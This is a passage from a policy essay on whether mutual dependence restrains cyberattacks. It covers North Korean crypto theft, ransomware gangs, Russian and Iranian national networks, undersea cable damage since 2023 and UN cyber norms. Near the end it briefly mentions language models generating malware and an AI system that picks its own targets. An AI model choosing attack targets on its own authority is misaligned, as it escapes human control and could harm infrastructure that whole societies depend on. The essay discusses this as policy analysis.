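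The thieves also have a stake in the value of the coins they stole. Companies and other bodies that control some of the coins froze nearly 2.7 billion dollars after the Binance theft. TRM Labs found that the thieves still held 2.4 billion dollars' worth of coins that nobody can freeze. If a panic cut the price of those coins by a quarter, North Korea would lose 600 million dollars. China's dollar holdings gave it a similar reason for caution in 2009.

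North Korea therefore has more to lose than its trade figures suggest. Nye judged its stake by its links to the world economy, which was reasonable in 2017, before most of these thefts. Losing the income from theft would probably matter to Kim Jong-un, because American intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that the stolen money pays for military development.

It is harder to show that this stake has made North Korea more careful. It is not known to have released another worm like WannaCry, and its big thefts have targeted specific victims. But the Bybit theft brought in more than 16,000 times what WannaCry had collected in its first week, so a government that cared only about money would also have moved from worms to targeted theft.

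### Criminals who need paying victims

Ransomware gangs depend on their victims more obviously. They get paid only if a victim has money, a way to send it and some reason to believe that paying will help. Nye compares some non-state attackers to parasites that suffer if they kill their host, but adds that others may be indifferent.

DarkSide was a criminal gang that rented its ransomware to partners, who broke into companies and shared the proceeds. In May 2021 one of these partners attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The ransomware locked office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Petrol stations ran dry while it was closed, and Colonial paid a ransom of about 4.4 million dollars.

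DarkSide then published a statement saying "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society" and promising to check the companies its partners wanted to attack. This reads like an admission that the gang had failed to control its own operation. Its partners chose the victims, and the gang learned afterwards that one victim supplied fuel to millions of people.

Fear of the police explains the apology at least as well as dependence does. The FBI had just named DarkSide as responsible, and the American government was treating the shortage as a national emergency. Within days the gang said it had lost access to some of its servers and was closing, and the Justice Department later recovered much of the ransom. DarkSide also wrote its software to skip computers set to Russian and several related languages. A gang with members in the region has reason to avoid annoying the local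 authorities, and skipping those computers did nothing to protect the Internet.

Criminals are also badly placed to protect the system they depend on, because they compete. Suppose 50 equal gangs extort the same pool of companies. If an attack earns one gang 5 million dollars but destroys 50 million dollars in future ransoms for all of them, the attacker loses only 1 million of those ransoms. Each gang has a reason to go ahead, although together they lose ten times what the attacker gains. North Korea commits most of the world's cryptocurrency theft, so it bears a much larger share of the loss when its attacks damage the system it steals from. In this respect, it has a better reason for care than a small gang.

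### Attackers who want the damage

Saboteurs do not need the victim to recover. In June 2025 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, took about $90 million in coins from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It deliberately made the coins useless by sending them to addresses from which nobody could withdraw them. North Korea's thieves, by contrast, would have lost their profit if Binance's coins had become worthless.

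But even this group confined its damage to Iran, and it announced the attack on social media. Saboteurs want an audience, and they need a working network to reach it. Nye similarly observed that terrorists had, by 2017, used the Internet more for recruiting and coordination than for destruction. He warned that this might change as criminals sold more destructive tools. A group that wants martyrs or general collapse would be much harder to dissuade, though good defences could still stop it.

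Iran's own reported attacks were similarly confined. In 2012 a virus called Shamoon destroyed data on some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and many people blamed Iran. Some analysts also blamed Iran for flooding American banks with disruptive traffic in 2012 and 2013 in retaliation for Stuxnet. Iran was under heavy sanctions and had less to lose online than the United States, but the targets belonged to its rivals. Damage to Aramco, a competing oil exporter, would do Iran little harm and perhaps some good.

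### National networks in Russia and Iran

A state can also lower its stake deliberately. Russia's "sovereign Internet" law of 2019 requires Internet providers to install equipment that the communications regulator controls. If the government declares a threat, the regulator can take control of how traffic moves through the country. The law also provides for a national version of the domain name system, so Russian addresses should keep working without the global one. Supporters presented the law as protection in case the United States tried to cut Russia off.

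Russia has practised disconnecting from the global Internet mostly in parts of the country. In an exercise in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign sites and apps for about a day. From 2025 the authorities also shut down mobile Internet in one region after another, usually citing the danger from Ukrainian drones. Card payments failed, and people could not order taxis or use online maps. The government responded with a list of approved Russian services that were supposed to keep working, and it was still extending this system at the start of 2026. The list can make a shutdown less inconvenient, but a few days without mobile service is far easier to withstand than months without foreign connections.

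Iran has gone further in practice. Its National Information Network links domestic data centres and services so that banks, hospitals and government offices can keep running when the state closes the foreign connections. During protests in November 2019, the government cut off almost all international traffic for about a week, and many domestic services survived. It did so again in June 2025, during the war with Israel, and in January 2026, during nationwide protests. The 2026 cut was at first so severe that phone calls and some domestic services also failed. Each time, businesses that sold online or worked for foreign clients lost their income.

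These shutdowns are some of the best evidence about the condition of concern. An Iranian leader who fears an uprising will impose on his own country the same loss that blowback is supposed to threaten. But he can choose when the shutdown starts, keep some officials online, and end it when the danger has passed. An attacker who broke the global Internet would have none of these advantages.

With the invented numbers from the earlier table, a national network that halved the high-stake state's share of the damage from a broad attack would cut blowback from 20 to 10 and total losses from 24 to 14. That is just below the gain of 15, so the attack would be worthwhile. But if running the country in isolation added another 3 in losses, the total would be 17, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. The Russian and Iranian shutdowns suggest that isolation does cause such losses, and that they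 grow the longer it lasts.

A national network also protects against only some kinds of damage. It may help when foreign routes or name servers fail, but it does not fix a Windows flaw on the computers inside it. Once WannaCry got into an isolated Russian network, it would have spread just as well. Isolation may even make attacks more likely, because foreigners who no longer use a country's networks lose little when someone breaks them.

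Both governments already censor the Internet, and control over routes makes censorship easier, so either could want such a network without planning a global attack. Building one is therefore poor evidence of aggressive intent, though it may later remove a reason for caution.

### Two kinds of indifference

Hayden's phrase "nothing to lose" covers two attitudes that people often discuss together, though attackers hold both much less often. An attacker may not care whether its victim's systems, such as those of a hospital or a pipeline, ever work again. Or it may not care whether the Internet as a whole keeps working, including cables, routing and payments everywhere.

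North Korea's thieves plainly don't care about Binance's customers, but they still need the networks they use to rob those customers. DarkSide wanted its victims to survive long enough to pay, but had no reason to care what happened to any one company after that. Predatory Sparrow wanted to make its victim suffer and to have the rest of the world hear about it.

Dependence should therefore protect the shared parts of the Internet from nearly all of these actors, but it should do little to protect individual victims. Even the shared parts are safe only if attackers can keep control of what they release. The attackers behind WannaCry probably needed a working Internet as much as any other thieves, yet their program spread wherever it could for most of a day.

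Few attackers seem indifferent to what happens to the Internet as a whole. A ruler who expects to lose power within days might be, or a group that wants general collapse. Such a group would also need the skill to do lasting damage. So far, mostly states and criminals who use the network themselves have had that skill, although AI systems may make it easier to acquire.

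## Undersea cables: accidents, sabotage and uneven dependence

Cutting an undersea cable takes far less skill than writing a worm. A ship can do it by lowering its anchor in the right stretch of shallow water, and the crew can blame the weather. Cables are among the parts of the Internet that mutual dependence should protect best. But since 2023 ships have damaged cables in the Baltic Sea, around Taiwan and in the Red Sea, and governments disagree about how much of the damage was deliberate.

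### How cables work and how crews repair them

A cable carries data as pulses of light through glass fibres. The light fades with distance, so a long cable has amplifiers every 50 to 100 kilometres. Stations on shore power them by sending electric current through the cable. In deep water the cable is about as thick as a garden hose. Near the coast, where boats fish and anchor, companies wrap it in steel wire and usually bury it about a metre below the seabed.

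When a cable breaks, routers in the networks at each end switch traffic to other routes, usually within minutes. This works only if other cables have spare capacity and the operator has arranged to use them. Most users then notice slower connections at worst, because their data travels farther.

Suppose n equal cables serve a route and each normally uses a fraction u of its capacity. The route can then lose k cables without running short as long as

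k ≤ n × (1 − u)

Burdette counted 14 cable systems across the Atlantic. If they had equal capacity and were half full, Europe and North America could lose seven before traffic exceeded the remaining capacity. An island with two half-full cables could lose one. Real cables differ greatly in size, and an operator may have no contract for the ones that survive, so traffic would exceed usable capacity after fewer cuts. Even so, the first few cuts cost little more than the repairs, while the last few can sever nearly all of a country's foreign connections.

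To find a break, engineers send light down the fibre and time the reflection. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass, so a reflection that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from 100 kilometres away. A repair ship sails to the spot, drags a hook along the seabed to lift the broken ends, and joins a new length of cable between them. The joining takes a day or so, but crews often wait much longer for a ship, calm weather or permission to work in a country's waters.

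### Why a broken cable proves little

The International Cable Protection Committee, which represents the industry, estimates that there are roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year. Fishing gear and anchors cause most of them, and earthquakes, currents and worn-out equipment cause many of the others. A broken cable is therefore very weak evidence of sabotage.

How strongly a long anchor drag points to sabotage depends on how often careless crews do the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that anchors break cables 50 times a year by accident and 5 times on purpose. An investigator who knows only that an anchor broke a cable should put the chance of sabotage at 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent. Now suppose that four in five saboteurs drag their anchor for 100 kilometres without stopping, but only one in 50 careless crews does. That makes four acts of sabotage and one accident a year, so a drag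 of that length raises the chance of sabotage to 80 per cent. If one careless crew in ten does it, the chance is only 44 per cent. Nobody has good figures for how often careless crews do this, which is one reason experts can disagree about the same ship's track.

A ship's Russian connection is weak evidence that it damaged a Baltic cable deliberately. Ships bound for St Petersburg sail over the cables between Finland and Estonia. Many of them belong to Russia's "shadow fleet", up to 1,000 ageing vessels that carry sanctioned Russian goods under other countries' flags, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. Old ships in poor repair are more likely to lose control of an anchor, so sanctions may have led to more broken cables without any order from Moscow.

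### The main incidents since 2023

| Date | Ship | Damage | Time to repair | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Two Chinese vessels (suspected) | Both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands | About 50 days | No conviction |
| October 2023 | Newnew Polar Bear | Gas pipeline and data cables in the Baltic | About six months for the pipeline | Hong Kong charged the captain in 2025 |
| February 2024 | Rubymar (suspected) | Three cables in the Red Sea | Months | None |
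| November 2024 | Yi Peng 3 | Sweden–Lithuania and Finland–Germany cables | Less than two weeks | Swedish investigators could not settle the cause |
| December 2024 | Eagle S | One power cable and four data cables | About six months for the power cable, weeks for the others | Dismissed in 2025, revived in August 2026 |
| February 2025 | Hong Tai 58 | One cable between Taiwan and the Penghu islands | Traffic moved to other cables | Captain jailed for three years |
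| September 2025 | Unidentified | Several cables in the Red Sea near Jeddah | Weeks or longer | None |
| December 2025 | Fitburg | Two data cables from Finland to Estonia | Traffic moved to other cables | Captain and boatswain jailed, verdict not final |

The Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-owned container ship, left its anchor on the seabed near the broken pipeline. It sailed home by the Arctic route before Finnish or Estonian investigators could question the crew, and in 2024 China concluded that the damage was an accident caused by a storm. A cable belonging to Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled telecoms company, broke nearby at around the same time. If the ship broke that cable too, then either Russia was not involved in the voyage or it accepted minor damage to its own infrastructure.

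A year later the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier, dragged its anchor across two cables within about a day. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, immediately said that nobody believed it was an accident. The ship waited between Denmark and Sweden for a month, and China let European officials aboard as observers. Swedish accident investigators reported in 2025 that they could not tell whether someone had released the anchor on purpose or the crew had failed to secure it.

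The crew of the Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil, blamed a technical fault for the fall of the ship's 11-tonne anchor, according to The Star's *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial* (2025). The Helsinki Court of Appeal accepted that the fall could have been an accident. But when the Finnish authorities called the ship that afternoon, the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secured. The Eagle S then dragged one for more than three hours and cut four more cables. The court found that it would have cut others if the authorities had not intervened.

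Even so, the prosecution accused the three officers of deliberately neglecting their duties while knowing that the anchor equipment was in bad condition, as the Helsinki District Court explained in *Käräjäoikeuden ratkaisu Eagle S -alukseen liittyvässä rikosasiassa* (2025). It never accused them of wanting to break the cables. The accusation is serious, but the officers could have been that reckless without instructions from a government.

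The officers have not yet stood trial on those facts. The district court dismissed the case in October 2025, ruling that under the law of the sea only the ship's flag state, the Cook Islands, or the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could prosecute. The appeals court overturned that decision on 27 August 2026, on the grounds that Finland had suffered the damage and that the later events were no accident. By late October the Supreme Court had received a request for leave to appeal, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026). The officers have left Finland. The power cable's owners want about €105 million from them, €55.3 million for repairs and the rest for lost income.

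### The Fitburg verdict

The Fitburg case is the best evidence so far of deliberate cable damage in the Baltic. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship Fitburg dragged an anchor chain and part of an anchor for about 130 kilometres on its way from St Petersburg to Israel. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor, to two years and ten months, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026). Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal.

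Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) gives the court's reasoning. The anchor's lock worked, and the anchor was up when the ship left port. Marks on the seabed ran to the edge of Russian waters, so the court concluded that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. The prosecution did not claim that the captain or the boatswain had lowered it or ordered it lowered. But the court found that both must have known about the anchor, and that the boatswain helped the ship keep dragging it for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact.

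The anchor crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two cables. The court found that the aim was to harm society as much as possible and that only chance kept the damage small. If the court is right, the limited damage is not evidence of restraint.

The court's finding that the two sailors acted intentionally doesn't establish who, if anyone, asked them to cause the damage. A higher court may also disagree about their intent or about Finland's right to try them. The damage happened outside Finnish territorial waters, and CircleID's *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage* explains that the district court claimed jurisdiction because the offences were intentional and had consequences in Finland, so intent affected jurisdiction as well as the sentence.

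### Who believes in accidents

Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told The Record in August 2026 that their governments were increasingly confident the Baltic incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. American and European security officials had leaned toward the same view in early 2025, according to the Washington Post. Another Baltic case supports this view. In January 2025 Sweden seized the cargo ship Vezhen over a broken cable to Latvia, then released it within days after a prosecutor concluded that bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship had caused the break.

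Others think this approach misses a campaign by judging one ship at a time. Sam Greene, introducing a study by the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, argues that Russia uses civilian ships with obscure owners because courts will then struggle to prove anything. He says that by treating cable damage as a series of maritime accidents, governments suggest to Moscow that they will not respond. He wants them to judge by the pattern of events as well as by proof in each case. Russia denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries.

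Greene is right that a government can learn more from several doubtful cases together than from any one of them. In the invented example, an apparent anchor accident had a 9 per cent chance of being sabotage if the investigator knew nothing else. If ten such incidents were independent, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one was deliberate, but less than a one in a billion chance that all ten were. The pattern is therefore much better evidence that some sabotage has probably happened than that Russia is behind the whole series.

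The number of broken cables also overstates the number of separate incidents, because a single anchor can break several. Windward, a company that sells maritime risk analysis, counted at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Two ships, the Eagle S and the Fitburg, together damaged seven.

The evidence best supports a mix of causes. At least one crew appears to have acted on purpose, the Eagle S officers may have made an accident much worse by refusing to stop, and some of the other ships were probably just badly run. No published evidence connects any of these voyages to an order from Moscow or Beijing.

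### Taiwan

Taiwan's Matsu islands lie close to the Chinese coast and depended on two cables to the main island. On 2 February 2023 a Chinese fishing boat apparently broke one, and six days later a Chinese cargo ship apparently broke the other. About 14,000 people had to share a slow radio link until the end of March. Taiwan's officials suspected Chinese vessels but did not claim proof of intent. The operator said ships had damaged the islands' cables more than 20 times in the previous five years, so both accidents and harassment were plausible.

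A Taiwanese court convicted the captain of the Hong Tai 58, a Togo-flagged ship with a Chinese crew, of deliberately damaging a cable to the Penghu islands. The ship had lingered near the cable in February 2025. The captain admitted at most to carelessness. Beijing dismissed the affair as an ordinary maritime accident, saying that such accidents happen more than a hundred times a year around the world. The figure is accurate, and the frequency of accidents helps anyone who wants to deny responsibility for damaging a cable.

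In January 2025 Taiwan's coast guard suspected a freighter, the Shunxing 39, of damaging the Trans-Pacific Express, a cable that China's telephone companies helped to pay for. Rough seas kept officers from boarding the ship, so they never established what had happened. If it was sabotage on China's behalf, part-ownership did not protect the cable. But other routes took over the traffic, so China lost little more than its companies' share of the repair cost.

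### The Red Sea and Syria

On 18 February 2024 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit the cargo ship Rubymar with a missile during a series of attacks on merchant ships. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned the ship, which drifted for days. On 24 February three cables broke nearby, and American officials blamed the anchor. HGC, a Hong Kong operator, estimated that the breaks affected a quarter of the traffic in the region. Repairs took months, partly because repair ships needed permission to work in a war zone that two rival Yemeni authorities claimed to govern.

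If the American account is right, the Houthis broke the cables without aiming at them. This spillover shows why the condition of control matters. A commander who wants to protect a cable may still fire at a ship that later breaks it.

In September 2025 several more cables broke near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and connections slowed in India, Pakistan and the Gulf. Microsoft warned cloud customers to expect delays. Some commentators suspected the Houthis, who denied it, while the International Cable Protection Committee thought a merchant ship's anchor was probably to blame. Repairs again took weeks or longer.

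Syria had a worse outage in June 2026, after damage to its cable from Tartous to Alexandria in Egypt. The state-owned operator called the damage "an act of sabotage" and said it had severely disrupted the Internet across the country, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*. The operator's claim is weak evidence of sabotage, but the outage shows that losing a cable does more harm to a country with few alternatives.

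### The Russian exercise near Svalbard

An attacker who cuts a cable with a ship's anchor can plausibly call it an accident. Navies also have more precise tools. Russia's secretive Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research (GUGI), for example, has small submarines that can work on the seabed at great depth.

In April 2026 Britain and Norway announced that they had uncovered a covert GUGI operation in northern waters. An attack submarine had entered the area to distract from the GUGI vessels, according to the British account in The Maritime Executive's *Russia Develops Untraceable Method to Disable Subsea Cables*. The British navy sent a frigate and a supply ship to follow them, and the submarines went home after being discovered.

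In September, two Western officials gave Reuters further details, which MarineLink reprinted in *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). They said the Russians had been near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, simulating the use of a new weapon that disables cables without leaving traces. Britain, Norway and the United States confronted the vessels and stopped them from finishing the exercise. The Russians did not damage either of the two 1,400-kilometre cables that connect Svalbard to the mainland and carry data from the world's largest satellite ground station.

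The officials spoke anonymously and would not explain how the weapon works, so its abilities remain uncertain. Their governments also had a reason to publicise it. British and Norwegian officials had taken their findings to Moscow in the hope that Russia would hesitate to use a weapon that others knew about. But Britain and Norway had publicly confirmed the basic operation months earlier.

If the weapon does leave no traces, secrecy would protect Russia from retaliation and harm to its reputation but not from blowback. Russia's investment in such a weapon therefore suggests that its planners worry mainly about how other states would respond. It might also be useful militarily, because a victim that cannot tell an attack from a fault will probably react more slowly.

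The officials said the exercise was preparation for a conflict with NATO. Like Volt Typhoon's access to American power companies, it suggests that the government behind it thinks such an attack could be worth the consequences in a war.

Western worries grew during the autumn. The CIA warned Poland that Russia might damage cables between Europe and the United States, according to a Newsweek report cited in Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years for deliberately damaging Gulf* (2026). In late October, *Russian boats spotted loitering over undersea cables connecting Europe and US* (Cawley, 2026) reported suspicious activity above such cables. But loitering is common. Windward counted 13,079 vessels that sailed slowly over or near sensitive infrastructure in the North Sea in 2025, 52 per cent more than in the previous year. Surveying a cable in international waters is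 legal, and most of those ships did no known damage.

### What attacker and victim lose

How much of the damage returns to the attacker depends heavily on which cables break, and how many.

| What breaks | Example | Victim's loss | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several regional cables | Finland–Estonia, 2025 | Mostly the repair | Almost nothing |
| All the cables to an isolated place | Matsu, 2023 | Most of its connections for weeks | Almost nothing |
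| One long-distance cable | Trans-Pacific Express, 2025 | The repair and perhaps some delay | A share of the repair, if its companies own part of the cable |
| Several cables on one long route | Red Sea, 2024 and 2025 | Slower service in many countries | Delays for its own users and trade on that route |
| Most of the cables across an ocean | None so far | Much of its foreign trade, finance and cloud services | Very large for China, probably smaller for Russia |

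Russia needs hardly any of the traffic between Finland and Estonia. The Helsinki court put the cost of the Fitburg's damage at around €1.9 million, and Russia bears almost none of such a loss. Harm to the attacker could not deter an attack like this even if the damage were a hundred times greater. The same is true of a cut that isolates Matsu or Svalbard, where the victim suffers far more. Mutual dependence gives almost no protection to small places with few cables, which need it most.

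A long-distance cable usually has owners and customers in many countries, including rivals of the country where it lands. Spare capacity weakens the entanglement this seems to create. As long as other cables can take the traffic, one cut does little harm to either the attacker or the victim, so it is nearly pointless unless the attacker wants to frighten people or test how they respond.

But if an attacker cuts enough cables, the rest cannot carry the traffic. If the 14 transatlantic systems carried equal traffic and ten failed, each of the remaining four would have to carry three and a half times its normal load. Banks, cloud companies and governments would compete for the remaining capacity. China sells to both sides of the Atlantic, so the damage to their economies would hurt it too.

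Russia would suffer less because it has large land connections to its neighbours, many Western services left the country after 2022, and sanctions have reduced its trade with Europe and America. In some cases it might even benefit, because Russian companies sell capacity on land routes between Europe and Asia. Those routes become more valuable when Red Sea cables fail, at least to customers still willing to buy from Russia.

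An attacker may also be able to cut a rival's connections without losing its own. Many long cables have a main line with branches to different countries, and cutting a branch disconnects one country from that cable while the main line keeps working for the others. China could therefore cut some of Taiwan's connections close to the island and keep its own, though it would still face the economic damage from a crisis over Taiwan.

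### Restraint, accidents or fear of NATO

Most of the damage since 2023 was local, easy to deny and fairly quick to repair. Accidents produce much the same pattern as saboteurs would if they wanted to send a warning without doing serious harm. Ships lose anchors in shallow, busy waters, where cables often have alternatives and repair ships are usually close. The pattern is evidence about restraint only if someone was attacking, which remains unproved for most of the incidents.

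The cases with good evidence of intent show little sign of deliberate restraint. The Fitburg's anchor crossed seven more cables and a pipeline, and the crew raised it only after the Finnish authorities had noticed.

If Russia ordered some of the damage, fear of NATO explains the method better than dependence does. Finland and Estonia are members, and an open attack on either could lead the alliance to invoke Article 5, its promise of mutual defence. A government that fears this will use civilian ships and keep the damage small enough for the victim to call it a crime. If Russia feared only the harm that cutting cables would do to itself, it would have no reason to hide its role, and it could safely do far more damage to Finnish cables than anyone has so far.

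NATO increased its patrols in the Baltic in January 2025, and nearly a year passed before the Fitburg damaged two cables. Saboteurs may have been more afraid of discovery, and captains who had read about the Eagle S may have checked their anchors more carefully. With so few incidents, the gap could easily have been luck.

Taiwan has no comparable treaty, but the incidents there look similar, with civilian ships, foreign flags and a handful of broken cables. NATO therefore can't be the whole explanation. China may fear an American response, or it may want to avoid building sympathy for Taiwan abroad. Some of its captains may be careless. Dependence could explain why nobody has tried to cut all of Taiwan's cables, but so could the fact that China has not gone to war over the island.

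The Houthis are the best available case for separating the effect of dependence from fear of retaliation, since the United States and Britain were already bombing them in early 2024. They boasted about attacking ships but denied attacking cables, and their leader said they had no intention of doing so. Yemen's Internet also needs these cables, and the Houthi-controlled telephone company part-owns one of the three that broke in February 2024. Dependence may well have contributed to that policy, but the Houthis also lacked submarines and had reasons not to anger neighbours such as Oman, so the evidence is only suggestive.

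Both kinds of restraint could weaken in a war between Russia and NATO. Fear of starting a war would no longer hold Russia back, and it would by then have lost most of its remaining trade with the West. Its forces would probably still spare the networks they were using themselves, as they did in parts of Ukraine, but they don't use the cables to Svalbard.

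## What states have promised at the United Nations

Russia, China and the United States have all accepted UN reports that call on states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure, meaning systems a society needs, such as power, water and telephones. They have also agreed that attacks on the Internet as a whole are a growing concern. These texts are useful evidence about shared dependence because they record what rivals say they have a common interest in protecting. But a government may also accept a text because it leaves the government free to do what it already wanted, so the exact wording and what happened afterwards both matter.

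### The infrastructure norm of 2015

In 1998 Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity, but the proposal failed to win consensus. The UN then turned to small panels called Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). The first, in 2004, failed because of American opposition, according to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank. In 2015 a panel of 20 experts, including one each from the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour. RUSI regards that agreement as the high point of the process.

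The panel's report, UN GGE (2015), singles out the norm on critical infrastructure as important. The full wording appears in *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019), a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Under the norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support computer activity "contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages critical infrastructure", or that otherwise impairs its use in serving the public.

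This norm is voluntary and covers only activity that international law already prohibits, so it is not a general ban on causing blackouts. In the final report of a later working group open to all UN members, UN OEWG (2025), states confirmed that the norms do not limit otherwise lawful action.

States have not settled what international law prohibits in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 of the 193 UN members as having published a position on how it applies there. A government accused of breaking into a foreign power company can often find a reading of the law under which it did nothing wrong.

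The norm may still affect reputations, because it gives other governments an agreed standard to cite when they condemn an attack. That raises N in the inequality. But N depends on attribution, and the 2015 experts cautioned that an indication that an attack came from a state's territory "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, according to the text in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal.

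The norm is not explicitly limited to peacetime, but it forbids much less in a war. The law of armed conflict allows an attack on a power station that supplies the enemy's army, provided the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Such an attack would not violate international law, so the norm would not forbid it. The experts noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which limit what armies may do, but added the qualifier "where applicable". RUSI reports that Russia and China had resisted direct references to the law of armed conflict, arguing that such references would legitimise conflict in cyberspace.

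The word "intentionally" also gives states an excuse. If Russia had admitted to NotPetya, it could have said it never meant to shut down hospital computers in Pennsylvania. The clause about impairing infrastructure may not require intent, but the norm's wording is ambiguous.

The norm also does not mention spying. According to RUSI, UN negotiators routinely leave espionage out because it is too politically difficult. SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon therefore fall outside the norm. Volt Typhoon arguably does too, since hidden access to a power company damages nothing until somebody uses it.

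The norm soon failed to prevent an attack of the kind it clearly covered. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, and in the same month hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack. Russia had itself started the UN talks, and a Russian expert had sat on the panel.

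### The public core of the Internet

The infrastructure norm protects systems that belong to particular countries, but entanglement should apply most strongly to the routing, naming and other systems that nearly everyone uses. In 2015 the Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders called these systems the "public core" in *The Public Core of the Internet*, written for a council that advises the Dutch government. He argued that the Internet's main protocols and infrastructure were a global public good, and that states should treat them as a neutral zone in which no government interferes for national ends. He was concerned about interference by intelligence agencies as well as by saboteurs.

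The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, engineers and scholars that included Nye, proposed the idea as a norm in 2017. It called on states and everyone else not to conduct or knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages" the public core's "general availability or integrity". It defined the core as the routing and forwarding of data, naming and numbering systems, the cryptography that establishes security and identity, and the physical transmission media.

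The commission's version was narrower than Broeders's. It covered only attacks so large that they would hurt almost any government that ordered them. It excluded tapping a cable or cutting one cable out of fourteen, because neither damages the Internet's general availability.

In 2021, another UN panel of experts and the first UN working group open to all members each issued a report. The experts described their report as adding "a layer of understanding" to earlier recommendations, according to the summary of the 2021 UN GGE report. Both bodies took up the commission's phrase about the Internet's "general availability or integrity" but left out the term "public core". The commission had used the phrase to say what nobody should do. The UN reports instead listed attacks on the infrastructure behind the Internet among the threats that worried states, and they left the number of norms at eleven.

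RUSI dismisses the commission's proposals as "either marginal or redundant". The charge of redundancy is partly fair, because each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical and could include the name servers and exchange points on its territory. But an attack on routing might do moderate harm in a hundred countries without seriously damaging any one country's designated systems. A separate norm would cover such an attack, which the existing norm on critical infrastructure may not.

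### The bargaining of July 2025

The second open working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Its members again called attacks that affect the "general availability or integrity of the Internet" a real and growing concern. They added that states need to secure undersea cables and satellite networks against malicious activity, and that computer attacks on infrastructure serving several countries could have effects around the world.

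Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* follows the successive drafts and shows what different delegations wanted. The table lists the disputes most relevant to shared infrastructure.

| Subject | Who pressed for it | Who had reservations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using computer networks for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | China, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba | United States, Italy, Brazil, El Salvador | The word "exclusively" came out |
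| Malware placed in infrastructure in advance | United States | No consensus | No mention |
| Protecting undersea cables | European Union, United States, Pacific Islands Forum, Malawi | None reported | A statement of need |
| Security risks of AI | Indonesia, Qatar, Singapore, the African Group and others | United States and Israel wanted less stress on risks, and the EU feared duplicating other talks | One short paragraph, shared with quantum computing |
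| Legally binding rules | Russia | The United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea wanted to concentrate on existing norms | States may consider new obligations "if appropriate" |

The missing sentence on prepositioning is the clearest sign of what the major powers want to keep. China had recently been accused of hiding in American infrastructure, so Washington had an obvious reason to raise the matter. But the United States had planted implants in Iranian networks under Nitro Zeus, and a general rule would have bound it too. Digital Watch doesn't name any state that objected, so it isn't safe to blame Beijing or Moscow.

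Members of the working group also expressed concern about the growing market for commercial hacking tools, but added that states could use such tools lawfully. Negotiators dropped the proposals for oversight. The group mentioned rising cryptocurrency theft as well, although Russia and Iran thought the subject was outside its mandate.

The working group noted that large language models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, for example by generating malware. This treats AI as a tool that helps a human attacker. Neither the group's paragraph on AI nor the eleven norms, which date from 2015, gives guidance on a system that picks its own targets.

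### A permanent forum with a veto

The 2025 report also created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, and has two thematic groups for more detailed work. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the forum has inherited all the old disagreements and a consensus rule that effectively gives every state a veto. The earlier groups at least had deadlines, which pushed delegates to settle on a text.

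At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia disputed how the UN's disarmament office had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, and insisted that states take every decision by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia did not block her election. But it joined Iran in asking for changes to the agenda, and the session ended with no agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned afterwards that if consensus meant unanimity, the new forum could stall as the old one had.

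Most of this had been resolved by the first plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July. States adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection, and López confirmed two pairs of countries to lead the groups, although Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that the members should have chosen the leaders. Of the 92 companies and research organisations that applied to take part, 50 were excluded because at least one state objected, and the objectors did not have to give a reason. Private companies run most of the cables, clouds and networks under discussion, so the delegates lost people who could have explained how damage spreads.

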